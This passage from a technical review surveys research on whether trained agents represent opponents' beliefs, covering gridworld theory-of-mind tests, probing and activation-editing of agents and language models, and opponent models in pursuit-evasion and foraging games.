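The networks did worst on trials in which the treats swapped places and then swapped back. The third column of the table gives an example, in which an opponent that missed both swaps ends up with a true belief. But networks trained without an opponent also did badly when the treats swapped places, so part of the difficulty may have been tracking the treats themselves.

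Narrower training gave much worse results. In one experiment, networks were trained on every trial without an opponent and every trial with a fully informed one, much like Penn and Povinelli's first two stages. They did not generalise well to any group with an uninformed or misinformed opponent.

On its own, this failure is weak evidence about what a network can represent. In the training trials, the correct answer was the large treat if the player was alone and the small one otherwise. A belief model and the rule "take the small treat if there is an opponent" both fit those trials perfectly, so nothing in the training favoured the belief model. Success after such narrow training would have been far more informative. Chimpanzees, by contrast, come to the test with years of experience of rivals that miss things.

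Michelson and colleagues also trained networks on one group at a time. Most networks trained on a group without an opponent did poorly on other groups without an opponent, even though the correct choice there is always the large treat. The groups differ in their patterns of placements and swaps, so these networks had trouble with unfamiliar patterns even when there was no opponent's belief to consider. Interpreting a failure on a new kind of belief therefore requires testing the network on the same events without an opponent.

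In the third chimpanzee experiment, subordinates did badly when the dominant was informed about one piece of food but not the other. Michelson and colleagues therefore expected networks trained on mixed beliefs like these to do well on uniform ones, where the opponent's beliefs about both treats are of the same kind. They expected networks trained on uniform beliefs to have more trouble with mixed ones. In trials with an opponent, however, accuracy was on average 10.2% higher for networks trained on uniform beliefs and tested on mixed ones than for the reverse. The standard deviation across pairs of groups was 21.3%, so the difference varied widely between pairs.

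Repeating the training could also produce different results. Three networks trained only on fully informed opponents varied widely when the opponent was wrong about the small treat alone, with a standard deviation of 24%. The small treat is the best choice against both kinds of opponent, so a network could have carried over the answer it learned in training. The typical standard deviation was only 2.65%, but results from a single trained network could still be misleading.

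Networks trained on other groups did worst on the group in which the opponent has no belief about the large treat and a false belief about the small one. This group includes the trial with two mistakes. The opponent chooses the best box by accident in 34.5% of the group's trials, compared with 20% or less in every other group. A player that always took the large treat when the opponent had never seen it would be wrong on those trials and right on the remaining 65.5%. A player could therefore score about two-thirds on this group without ever working out where the opponent will go.

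The shelter game can be extended in the same way. Suppose the pursuer watches the evader enter R, then misses both its crossing to L and its crossing back. The pursuer still assigns probability 0.9 to R, where the evader now is. An evader that models this belief moves to L and survives with probability 0.9. One that learned to stay whenever the pursuer missed its latest crossing remains in R and survives with probability 0.1.

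The new history distinguishes these two rules, which histories A and B cannot do. Some other rule could still explain a success, such as "move if the pursuer last saw me here". But an evader using that rule would have to remember where the pursuer last saw it, not just whether the view was clear. Several histories of this kind that were absent from training, each with a matching control, would be more informative than a larger number of games like those in training.

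### Which step fails to generalise

A wrong choice in *Standoff* could come from losing track of the treats, misjudging what the opponent saw or drawing the wrong conclusion from it. In a follow-up study, Michelson, Sanyal and Kunda, in *Leveraging first-person experience to infer third-person beliefs in a competitive gridworld task*, separated these steps. Their player works as follows:

1. Perception modules find the treats at each time step and determine whether the opponent could see them.
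2. Belief modules combine these observations to estimate where the player and the opponent each think the treats are.
3. Decision modules predict which box the opponent will choose, then pick the best one left for the player.

When every module followed hand-written rules, the player chose correctly every time. Michelson and colleagues then replaced one module at a time with random output. Replacing the module that judges what the opponent can see reduced accuracy the most on the hardest trials, which include all those with a misinformed opponent.

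They next replaced modules with small neural networks and trained the player on narrow sets of trials. The networks learned only from the player's final choice, with no labels for what the opponent saw or believed. The module for the opponent's view generalised worst. After training on the simpler sets, players that used it were right on only 40% to 52% of the hardest trials. The module for the opponent's belief generalised to those trials once training included some simple cases of an uninformed opponent.

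In these experiments, it was harder to learn what the opponent saw than what it would believe as a result, even though the first task only requires detecting whether a wall blocks the opponent's view. A fully informed opponent never misses anything that matters. If training includes only opponents like this, a module that always reports a clear view leads to the right choice every time, so training never corrects it for ignoring the wall.

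Michelson and colleagues then asked whether a player's own experience could help. According to simulation theory in psychology, people understand others by imagining themselves in the same situation and using their own minds as a model. The researchers modeled this by using the same network weights for the player's modules and the opponent's. They trained these weights from both points of view in one version and only from the player's own in another.

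Sharing weights did not reliably improve performance on new kinds of trials. One difficulty is that the player normally sees every event, so it does not learn from its own experience how missing an event can lead to a false belief. Michelson and colleagues hid parts of the player's view at random, raising the chance of hiding each time step to 50% during training. The player formed several beliefs from different partial views and combined them. This helped the shared modules that locate treats, but did not consistently help the others. These modules were simple feedforward networks, and Michelson and colleagues think recurrent networks or transformers might generalise better.

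*A Modular Framework for Analyzing Theory of Mind Learning in Competitive Tasks* (2025), a short account of the project, lists swapping roles with the opponent as another way to give the player this experience. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents had this experience because the same network played both sides. Such a network may learn as a seeker how missing a movement leads to a false belief, but the results with shared weights are a reason not to assume that it uses this knowledge as a hider.

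## Decoding and altering what a trained agent represents about others

Michelson and colleagues could tell which step of their player's reasoning failed because they had built the player from modules with known functions. An ordinary trained network has no labelled parts. If an evader has learned to estimate what its pursuer believes, the estimate is somewhere among a few hundred numbers that change at every step of the game. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from the network's internal activity. They can also perform a causal intervention, in which they change the activity and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as they predicted.

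### Training a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether an evader's hidden state contains b, the probability that the pursuer assigns to shelter L. They freeze the evader so that it stops learning, then run it through thousands of games. At a chosen moment in each game they record the hidden state h, a list of perhaps 128 numbers, along with the true value of b, which they can calculate if they programmed the pursuer. On most of the games they fit

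b̂ = w · h + c,

where w has one weight for each number in h, and c is a constant. They then measure how closely b̂ matches b in the remaining games. To decode a category, such as which of three places an agent is heading for, they fit a set of weights for each category and pick the category with the highest total.

Researchers deliberately keep the probe simple because a large network trained on h might work out b for itself from information about the game, and its success would then reveal little about the evader. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the values in h.

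A probe can predict b perfectly even when the evader has no estimate of b. In the shelter game, an evader that follows a line-of-sight rule stores only one bit, v, which records whether the pursuer had a clear view. v is 1 in history A, where b is 0.9, and 0 in history B, where b is 0.1. A probe trained on these two histories learns b̂ = 0.1 + 0.8v, which gives the correct value for both.

Testing the probe on another history would reveal the mistake. Suppose the pursuer watches the evader enter L but doesn't see it cross to R and back. The present scene is the same as in A and B, but b is now 0.9 while v is 0. The probe therefore reads 0.1 from the line-of-sight evader, whereas it should read about 0.9 from an evader that models beliefs.

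### Controls for probes

Researchers can run the same kind of probe on the raw observations to check whether the network has computed anything that a probe couldn't read directly from its input. For an agent with memory, a fair comparison uses the whole record of observations, since the latest one leaves out the past. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, made this comparison with language models that played games against opponents with hidden properties. Probes of the models' activity could estimate how often an opponent favoured each of two actions. But a linear predictor that received only the game record did nearly as well, because counting an opponent's past actions gives a close estimate of its strategy. The opponent's type depended on the record in a more complicated way, and the linear predictor was near chance at identifying it, while the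 probes did better.

An untrained network is a second useful control. Even with random weights, a recurrent network's hidden state retains traces of the last few observations and combines inputs in ways that a linear probe could not. A probe on the hidden state can therefore outperform one on the raw observations before the agent has learned anything. The untrained network should receive the observations from the trained agent's games, because it would play badly on its own and encounter different situations.

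Researchers can also shuffle the labels, pairing each hidden state with the value of b from another game, to find the score that a probe can reach from the overall frequency of each label. The way they shuffle determines which explanation they test. *A normative theory of social conflict* (2023) relates the beliefs that a model attributes to fighting mice to a marker of their recent brain activity. As a control, the researchers shuffled these beliefs among the winners and, separately, among the losers. A brain area that registered only whether a mouse had won would match the shuffled beliefs as well as the real ones.

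The same method would work for an evader in a game where b takes many values. Researchers could shuffle b only among games in which the pursuer had an equally clear view of the last crossing. If the probe did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, the hidden state would have to contain something about b beyond the line-of-sight bit.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. In *SkyNet* (2026), a linear probe on a card-playing agent's network could not estimate the total of the opponent's hidden cards any better than guessing the average. On a version of the agent trained to make extra predictions, the probe explained only about 17% of the variation in the total. *SkyNet* concludes that the original agent discards the information, but the agent might instead hold it in a form that a linear probe misses.

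### Partners' targets and abilities

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) looked for one agent's intentions inside another in an early study of this kind, *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* Three agents moved around a plane with three landmarks. Their reward was higher when every landmark had an agent close to it and lower when they collided, so the best arrangement was one agent per landmark. Each agent observed 14 numbers, which gave its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents, but not where the other agents were heading.

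After training the agents, Matiisen and colleagues ran 4,000 episodes of 25 steps and trained separate probes for each step to predict each agent's final landmark. Probes trained on an agent's first hidden layer predicted the other agents' landmarks with 50% to 70% accuracy, compared with 33% by chance, and their accuracy rose during the episode. Probes trained on the raw observations or the second hidden layer were less accurate, and those trained on the agent's actions did no better than chance. The researchers suggest that the second layer relates more to what the agent itself will do.

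Under the original training method, one agent took landmark 3 in 99% of the episodes in which the team covered all three landmarks, so a probe could predict that agent's target almost perfectly by always giving the same answer. The researchers removed such habits by changing the order of the agents in each training episode, then probed the agents trained this way.

The habits also made the original agents poor at working with new partners. The researchers paired each agent with two partners that each always went to a fixed landmark, leaving the third free. With the agent that favoured landmark 3, the team covered all three landmarks in 78% of episodes when landmark 3 was free, but in only 5% or 2% when one of the others was free. Agents trained in changing orders did about as well with these partners as with each other. The agents that failed to generalise were therefore trained differently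 from those whose intentions were decoded.

The study does not report a control with an untrained network. This would have been useful because an agent's target is often the nearest free landmark, and 128 random units might make that landmark easier to decode than 14 raw numbers do. The agents also had no memory, so the probes could find only what the network computed from the present scene. An evader built this way would have a reactive policy, and its activity would be identical in histories A and B.

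Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, used agents with memory and varied how much they needed to know about their partners. The game was a version of Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points for delivering soup. A partner could either prepare ingredients or serve, and had a separate speed for each job. The researchers trained recurrent agents under three conditions:

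- In the full condition, the agent met many different partners and had an extra action that told the partner which job to do.
- In the single-partner condition, it trained with only one partner.
- In the non-influential condition, it met the full range of partners but could not assign their jobs.

The researchers then tested agents from each condition with 46 partners in five kitchen layouts, running every combination 20 times. They trained linear probes to read a partner's speed at each job from the agent's hidden state, averaged over the episode so far. At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers. Their accuracy then rose in all three conditions, with the largest rise in the full condition. Accuracy was lowest in the non-influential condition, even lower than for agents trained with a single partner.

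This suggests that agents represent a partner's abilities more clearly when the information affects what they should do. A seeker's belief, for example, does not affect what hiders in a locked shelter should do.

Probes could decode something about new partners' speeds from the memory of the single-partner agents, even though these agents had never needed to tell one partner from another. A probe's success therefore needs careful interpretation. A fast partner changes the kitchen faster, and a recurrent network may keep some record of this whether or not the agent needs it. Even in the full condition, the probes may have decoded the agent's own decisions. An agent that keeps sending its partner to serve has probably met a fast server, and its memory may contain those instructions, which a probe could use to predict the partner's speed.

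In another experiment, the partner's strengths reversed halfway through a 600-step episode. Soup production recovered after the switch, the agent sent its partner to the other job, and the agent's hidden states moved towards those typical of the new kind of partner. Activity and behaviour therefore changed together, but this does not show that one causes the other, because Mon-Williams and colleagues did not alter the hidden state to see whether the agent would assign different jobs. As future work, they suggest starting an agent with the memory from an earlier episode. They also leave open whether agents like these can represent how others perceive them, which is closer to what an evader would need.

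### Opponents' strategies

In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo probed an agent and altered its activity. The agent played matching pennies using a recurrent network with 128 units, whose only inputs were the agent's last choice and the outcome. Its possible opponents were 503 programmed strategies in eight classes. Some repeated a fixed pattern, others copied the agent's choice from a few rounds earlier, and others learned from rewards. The agent trained against 310 strategies from three classes. It faced a new opponent every 150 rounds and was never told which one. After training, it adapted to a new opponent within about 20 rounds, and it could also adapt to classes missing from its training.

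A probe identified a training opponent's type from the agent's hidden state with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds and 100% after 50. The same probe still worked after the agent had played others for 450 rounds, so the agent seemed to represent each type stably.

Ostrow and colleagues then moved the hidden state from the region for one opponent to the region for another, using

s′ = s + Wᵀ(ĉ − Ws).

Here s is the hidden state, Ws gives its coordinates along the directions that the probe reads, and ĉ gives the coordinates the researchers want. The formula replaces the old coordinates with the new ones and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged. The researchers chose directions that did not feed directly into the agent's choice of action, so any effect had to be indirect. The agent's rewards fell to chance level.

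This is better evidence than a probe alone, because it shows that changing the activity affects play. But almost any sufficiently disruptive change could reduce rewards to chance, and the study does not report a comparison with equally large changes in random directions. Predicting the agent's new choices would have been more convincing. For example, if the researchers moved the agent's state to the region for an opponent that repeats left, left, right, the agent should start playing the best replies to that pattern.

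Two of the eight classes of opponents looked for biases in the agent's recent choices and exploited them. Such an opponent estimates what the agent will do next. Ostrow and colleagues decoded only the opponent's type, but researchers could also train a probe to test whether the agent's activity encodes that estimate.

Matiisen and colleagues decoded intentions, Mon-Williams and colleagues decoded abilities, and Ostrow and colleagues decoded strategies. The belief that matters for an evader is its pursuer's belief about where the evader is. None of these studies decoded a belief of that kind, so none is evidence that agents model such beliefs.

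### Whether an agent uses what a probe can read

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes a simple intervention on a network trained on records of moves in the board game Othello. A small nonlinear probe could recover the state of individual squares from the network's activity with an error rate of about 2%. Researchers could then edit that activity so that the probe decoded a different board, without changing the record of moves. If the network's predicted moves are legal on the edited board, this is strong evidence that it uses its internal representation of the board to choose them.

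*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to an agent that learned from rewards in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Its recurrent network processes each observation several times before the agent moves. For every square, the researchers trained one probe to predict which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all, and another to predict how the agent would next step onto it. The probes did far better on the network's activity than on the raw observations. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the decoded plans became more accurate.

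They then designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. To make the agent take the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activity for squares on the short route, and its weights for the correct direction to the activity at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 98.8% of attempts when they edited its planned movements in the network's last layer, and pushed a box the long way in 80.6% when they edited its plans for the box.

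Random vectors of a similar size, added as a control, produced the long route in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts. The first figure had a standard deviation of 38 percentage points across sets of random vectors. An intervention can therefore produce the predicted behaviour quite often without altering the intended representation.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult levels that they had not designed for the purpose. They made the smallest change to the network's activity that would raise the probe's output to a chosen value, then checked whether the agent acted accordingly. The table lists each probe's accuracy and the effect of these edits. Accuracy is an F1 score, which falls if a probe gives false alarms or misses true cases. In the best-case test, they tried several alternatives and counted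 a success if any worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score, out of 100 | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the agent's direction was fairly accurate, but edits based on it rarely changed what the agent did. One possible reason is that the agent works out its movements from its plan for the boxes, so changing the record of those movements leaves the plan intact. Another, suggested by Taufeeque and colleagues, is that they edited one square at a time while the activity for other squares still held the old plan. Bush and colleagues edited several squares, repeatedly, in levels with an obvious alternative route, which may explain their much higher success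 rate. The small effect shows that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the information matters, though it does not prove that the agent ignores the information. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces how the weights of such a network build its plans.

Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap in language models. In four of five comparisons, probes on the models' activity estimated hidden features of a game more accurately than the models did when asked. But shifting the activity towards a particular belief changed the models' choices only weakly. Acting optimally on the decoded beliefs would have improved their payoffs in about 95% of games. The tests used Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss because researchers can access these models' internal activity. The beliefs were about features such as hidden cards and the opponent's strategy, so a model could hold them without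 representing what the opponent believed.

### Moving activity from one history to another

Researchers can also intervene without a probe, by copying activity between two runs of the same network:

1. They choose two histories that differ in the feature of interest and note what the agent does in each.
2. They run the agent through one history and record its activity at a chosen point.
3. They predict what the agent would do in the other history if that activity carried the feature.
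4. They run the other history, replace the activity at the matching point with the recording, and compare the agent's action with the prediction.

For the evader in the shelter game, for instance, activity from history A inserted into history B should make it move.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) used this method to trace how language models answer questions about characters' beliefs. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer updates a list of numbers for every token, so researchers can choose which token's numbers to replace and at which layer.

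In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains. In a second story, Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, then Bob fills the bottle with water. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the question from the second story into the first. In Llama-3-70B, copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" to the first story's question. By that stage, the activations already contained the answer to the second story.

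Between layers 34 and 52, the same replacement made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This makes sense if the activity at that stage points to the drink mentioned first, which is beer in the first story and tea in the second. Prakash and colleagues had predicted this answer from their account of how the model works. General disruption would be unlikely to produce it so consistently, so it is more convincing evidence for their account than a drop in accuracy would be.

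The researchers then studied what happens when one character can see another. If the story states that Carla cannot observe Bob's actions, the model should answer "unknown" when asked what she believes is in his bottle. The researchers replaced the model's activity for the sentences about who could see whom with its activity for those sentences in a story where Carla could observe Bob. The model then named the drink Bob had poured.

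This worked when they replaced the activity for those sentences in layers 10 to 23, or the activity for the question after layer 31. In the layers between, only replacing both together worked. Prakash and colleagues explain this with a mechanism they call a lookback, in which the model attaches a marker to the sentence about visibility and a matching marker to the question. It later uses the match to fetch information about the observed character. In the layers between, replacing only one marker breaks the match.

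Each test used 80 cases that the model answered correctly without intervention. This requirement excluded fairly few cases, since an earlier version of the paper by Prakash and colleagues reports that Llama-3-70B was right 95.7% of the time when characters could not see each other and 99% of the time when the story stated who could see whom. The researchers found similar results in two other models.

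These experiments come much closer to belief modelling than decoding a partner's speed does, but they still differ from an evader's situation in important ways. The stories state who can see whom, whereas an evader would have to work this out from walls and positions, which Michelson and colleagues found was the hardest step for their networks to learn. In the examples above, a character who misses an action is ignorant of it rather than holding a false belief about it. The mechanism is also close to a line-of-sight rule, because it checks whether Carla had a view and then looks up what Bob did. The model only answers a question about the characters, so the experiments do not show that it would use their beliefs to choose a move against them.

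Other work suggests that representations like these are fragile. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on the activity of attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. According to a review, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the probes could separately decode what a story's protagonist believed and what an all-knowing reader would believe. Shifting the activity along the directions the probes had learned changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs.

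*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) compared models of different sizes and with different training. It included control tasks, which in probing research usually means training the same probe on arbitrary labels to see how much it can memorise. It concluded that the models' representations of others' beliefs had real structure and were not by-products of spurious correlations. Larger and fine-tuned models had better representations, but changes to the wording of the prompt could disrupt them. The review reports that the representation of the knowledgeable reader's view was fairly stable, while the representation of other people's beliefs shifted even with changes that should not matter. A probe that reads an evader's estimate of b in one layout might therefore fail in another.

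Bortoletto and colleagues also found that editing a model's activity could correct its wrong answers about beliefs. This shows that the edited activity influences the answers, but it is less specific evidence than the switch from "coffee" to "beer", because an edit that favoured correct answers in general could have the same effect.

### What researchers have decoded from evaders

No published study seems to have decoded a trained evader's estimate of a pursuer's belief, or altered that estimate to see whether the evader moves differently. The closest studies either decode other information from agents that face pursuers or calculate the estimate without learning.

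In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent agents to find food and water while avoiding predators in a simulated world of 96 by 96 squares. An agent could see only a 9-by-11 window around itself, and predators chased agents that came into their line of sight. The researchers decoded the agent's own past and future positions from its hidden state of 512 numbers, but they did not try to decode what a predator had seen or where it expected the agent to be. If the predators stopped chasing once they lost sight of an agent, they would have had few beliefs for the agent to model. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man, a game with pursuers, but that evidence again concerns the agent's own plans.

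*HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2024) comes closer to measuring one agent's estimate of another's belief. In its pursuit-evasion game, the evader knows both players' exact positions, while the pursuer knows its own position only roughly and does not know the evader's. The algorithm calculates the evader's estimate of the pursuer's belief and uses it to choose the evader's moves. Because this calculation is built in, it is not evidence that an evader would learn to make it. Designers can also train an agent to output an estimate of its opponent's belief, but finding the estimate inside that agent would then be expected.

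A program like this could still supply labels for probing a trained evader. At some stages of its games, the pursuer's actual belief differs from the belief the evader infers, so researchers would have to choose which one to train their probe on. An evader can act only on what it can infer from its own history, so using the pursuer's actual belief could make an evader that reasoned well appear to make mistakes.

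## Reinforcement learning agents given a model of their opponent

Designers can build a component into an agent that estimates something about its opponent, instead of searching a trained network for such an estimate. They then know where the estimate is and what it refers to, and they can remove the component to see how much worse the agent plays. Papers call these components opponent models or even theory of mind, but most of the components predict the opponent's position, type or goal, and only a few predict its beliefs.

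### Predicting where the opponent is

In the pursuit game of La Gatta, Mutzari and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Communication under Threat*, looking for the evader is dangerous. A pursuer and an evader move around a square map one kilometre wide, and neither normally sees the other. At any step the pursuer can request the evader's position, but the request also gives away its own, and the evader then shoots at it. The shot hits with probability

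2^(−r/r_e),

where r is the distance between them and r_e is the shooting radius. If r_e is 50 metres, the shot hits a pursuer 50 metres away half the time and one 200 metres away about 6% of the time. The pursuer wins by getting within 25 metres of the evader. The evader stays free if a shot hits the pursuer or time runs out.

La Gatta and colleagues' system, SHADOW, divides the pursuer into modules. One steers, another decides when to make a request, and a third predicts where the evader is from its last known position and the time since then. The third module outputs a position and a number σ for its uncertainty. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, training minimises

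d/(2σ) + ½ log σ,

where d is the distance between the predicted and true positions. A large σ makes errors less costly but increases the second term. The loss is lowest when σ equals the average error, so σ comes to measure how far off the prediction is likely to be.

In 500 test games, the SHADOW pursuer caught the evader 62% of the time. The rate was 57.6% for a pursuer that made a request every 40 steps and 27.6% for one that made a request every 50 steps. SHADOW's σ tended to rise over the 20 steps before a request but not before other steps, which suggests that the pursuer made requests when its prediction was becoming unreliable.

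The evader has the same modules except the one for requests, and its prediction module estimates where the pursuer is. The 2025 version of *Strategic Communication under Threat* reports an ablation, an experiment that removes a component to measure its contribution.

| Agents with a prediction module | Games in which the pursuer caught the evader |
|---|---|
| Neither | 47.2% |
| Pursuer only | 65.8% |
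| Evader only | 17.0% |
| Both | 62.0% |

Giving the evader a module reduced captures by 30 percentage points when the pursuer had none. When the pursuer also had one, captures fell by less than four points, with a standard error of about three points, so the drop could be chance. The evader learns the pursuer's position only when the pursuer makes a request. Pursuers with a module made fewer requests, which may have left the evader's module with too little information to be useful.

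Evaders trained with two other methods were harder to catch than SHADOW's own. The same pursuer caught them in only 37% and 29% of games, so how an evader learns can matter as much as whether it has this module.

Both modules represent zeroth-order beliefs, but this game would also suit a first-order one. A request informs both players at once, so the evader knows where it was when the pursuer last made a request and how long ago that was. The pursuer's module makes its prediction from the same two facts. An evader with a copy of that module could therefore work out where the pursuer expects it to be, apart from some error due to noise in the transmitted positions. This would be useful because in the example games the pursuer often circles the evader's predicted position between requests. SHADOW's evader has no such copy, and a simple rule like "turn sharply after each request" might give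 much of the same benefit.

### Keeping a list of possible positions

On a map made of connected points, pursuers can list every place where the evader might be. In *R2PS*, two pursuers can see only two steps away, while the evader sees everything. The pursuers know where the evader starts and update their list after each move:

1. If they can see the evader, they reduce the list to its position.
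2. If they can't, they add every point that the evader could have reached in one step from a point on the list.
3. They then remove every point they can currently see, because the evader is not there.

Suppose the pursuers last saw the evader at point 5 on a straight street. After one unseen move, the list of its possible positions is 4, 5 and 6, and after two it is 3 to 7. If a pursuer can then see that 3 and 4 are empty, 5, 6 and 7 remain.

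The pursuers also give each point a weight by assuming that the evader is equally likely to stay or to move to any neighbouring point. Point 5 then has a probability of 1/2, point 6 has 1/3 and point 7 has 1/6, because more two-step routes end at 5. Pursuers that used these weights caught the evader more often on all ten test maps than pursuers that planned for the worst position on the list. On the Scotland Yard map, for example, the weights raised the success rate from 44% to 63%. Planning for the worst case made the pursuers too cautious when the list was long, and they sometimes stopped moving.

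*R2PS* then used reinforcement learning to train pursuers that receive both the list and the weights. They first faced an evader that plays perfectly against pursuers with full sight. This evader bases its moves only on the current positions and the pursuers' next move. On a map of the area around Times Square, the pursuers caught it in 95% of games. They caught a second evader, trained specifically against them, in only 27%.

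Some of the second evader's success came from the pursuers' mistaken beliefs about where it would go. When *R2PS* replaced the assumption of random movement with the evader's real habits, captures rose from 27% to 42% around Times Square and from 55% to 81% around the Eiffel Tower. The evader sees the whole map, so it could in principle reconstruct the pursuers' list and weights, but it could also have learned which routes these pursuers search badly. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

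### Recognising the type of opponent

An agent can also choose its strategy by working out what kind of opponent it faces. Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments* with two pursuing drones, one flying above the buildings and the other among them. They used level-k reasoning, an idea from behavioural game theory in which each player assumes its opponents reason at one level below its own.

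In Kalanther and colleagues' work, the level-0 evader follows a fixed policy that ignores the pursuers, and the level-0 pursuers learned to catch it. The level-1 evader learned to escape those pursuers, and the level-1 pursuers learned to catch the level-1 evader. The researchers then trained a classifier to guess the evader's level from what the pursuers had seen so far. During a game, the pursuers switch to the policies trained against the guessed level.

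| Pursuers at the start | Evader | Wins without the classifier | Wins with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Level 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Level 0 | Level 1 | 3% | 28% |
| Level 1 | Level 1 | 60% | 45% |
| Level 1 | Level 0 | 10% | 18% |

The classifier helped when the team started with the wrong policies, but hurt performance in one of the two cases where the team started with the right ones. The classifier was 98% accurate in training, where pursuers never changed policy during a game. In real play they did, and the classifier took longer to identify the evader.

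An agent's level records the order in which the designers trained it, although the names of the levels suggest that the agent thinks about what its opponents think. A level-5 evader might hold no first-order beliefs. A level-1 evader is a network that has practised against one particular team of pursuers. It reduced that team's win rate from 80% to 3%, but it could have done so by learning where the team tends to look.

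### Predicting where the opponent is going

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, released in October 2026, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) studied goals in a foraging game. Two agents compete for five or seven pieces of food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each sees only a few squares around itself. Neither is trying to catch the other, but knowing where the opponent is heading saves an agent from running to food that the opponent will reach first.

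The agent's opponent model is a transformer, the type of network that language models use. It reads up to 50 past observations and produces a heatmap showing the probability that each square is the opponent's destination. The agent's main network receives this heatmap as an extra layer on its map of walls and food.

The agent is not told during a game where its opponent is going, so Petran and Edelkamp add the labels afterwards by working backwards through the finished game. If the opponent ate a piece of food at step 30 and its previous one at step 18, the label for the steps in between is the square where it ate at step 30. If the opponent never ate again, the label is the square where it finished. They blur each label slightly so that the penalty is smaller for predictions closer to the correct square.

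The heatmap also had to be trained before the rest of the agent. In early trials without this step, the heatmap started out as noise, and the main network learned to ignore it and never started using it again. An agent can therefore have an opponent model without using it.

To measure how much a trained agent relied on its heatmap, Petran and Edelkamp set every square of the heatmap to zero during test games. On the map with seven widely spread pieces of food, with the shortest sight and the more reliable of two training methods, the agent's average fell from 3.33 pieces to 2.23. An agent trained without a heatmap averaged about 2.7. The agent with the blank heatmap did worse, probably because it had learned to depend on the heatmap and had never been given a blank one during training.

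The less reliable training method gave a different result. On the map with five pieces placed close together, again with short sight, the agent with an opponent model collected 0.57 more pieces than the one without. Blanking the heatmap reduced this advantage only to 0.53. The model had made training more stable, but the trained agent hardly used its predictions. Petran and Edelkamp trained each version only three times, and they note that the model also gave the agent access to past observations that the comparison agent never saw. Some of the model's benefit might come from this history rather than from predicting goals.

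### An opponent whose goal is the agent itself

Petran and Edelkamp also tested their agents against a tracker, which sees the whole map and goes for the food nearest the agent to keep the agent from getting it. With the reliable training method, the advantage from the opponent model shrank to 0.12 pieces of food with short sight and 0.02 with longer sight, both well within the variation between training runs.

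Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that the heatmap adds less to what the agent knows about the tracker than about another forager. The tracker's destination depends on where the agent is, which the agent already knows, while another forager's depends on plans that the agent can't see and has to infer from the forager's movements. The heatmap still helped somewhat against the tracker, since blanking it when the agent had short sight left the agent with about 0.4 fewer pieces of food. They think it helped the agent detect the tracker's approach.

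A pursuer resembles the tracker because its goal is the evader. A pursuer that can see everything heads for the evader's location, so the evader gains little from a model that predicts the pursuer's destination. A pursuer with limited sight heads for where it believes the evader is. In history B of the shelter game, the evader is in L but the pursuer will probably search R. The evader can't work this out from its own position alone, so predicting the pursuer's destination is useful here.

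This also makes goals and beliefs hard to tell apart. Suppose researchers trained a network to produce a heatmap from many shelter games, using the shelter that the pursuer searched as the label. It would learn to give L a probability of 0.9 in history A and 0.1 in history B, which are the values of b. But the labels record only where the pursuer went, so the network could produce these numbers from a line-of-sight rule.

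Someone could then bolt shelter L so that the pursuer can search only R. The pursuer may still believe that the evader is in L, but it will go to R. A heatmap trained on games with both shelters open might keep predicting L in history A. An evader that separately estimates what the pursuer believes and what the pursuer can do would be more likely to predict that the pursuer will go to R.

Some methods that predict goals have names that suggest they also model beliefs. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to recognise a partner's intentions from a fixed list, such as picking up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked. It calls this a form of theory of mind, but the network does not estimate the partner's beliefs.

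### Predicting what the opponent believes

The clearest built-in model of beliefs is the one by Moreno and colleagues, whose definitions of zeroth-order and first-order belief appear in the opening section. Their agent learns to predict another agent's belief in three steps:

1. It learns a zeroth-order belief. A recurrent network condenses the agent's own history into a code, and a second network turns the code into a probability distribution over the state of the game. Training raises the probability that this distribution gives to the true state.
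2. After a game, it receives the other agent's history and runs it through its own networks. This gives the belief it would have held in the other agent's place. It draws K possible states from that belief, and the collection stands in for what the other agent believed.
3. It learns to predict this collection from its own history alone.

The loss for the third step is

L1 = −E[ log p(b0(j) | code(i)) ],

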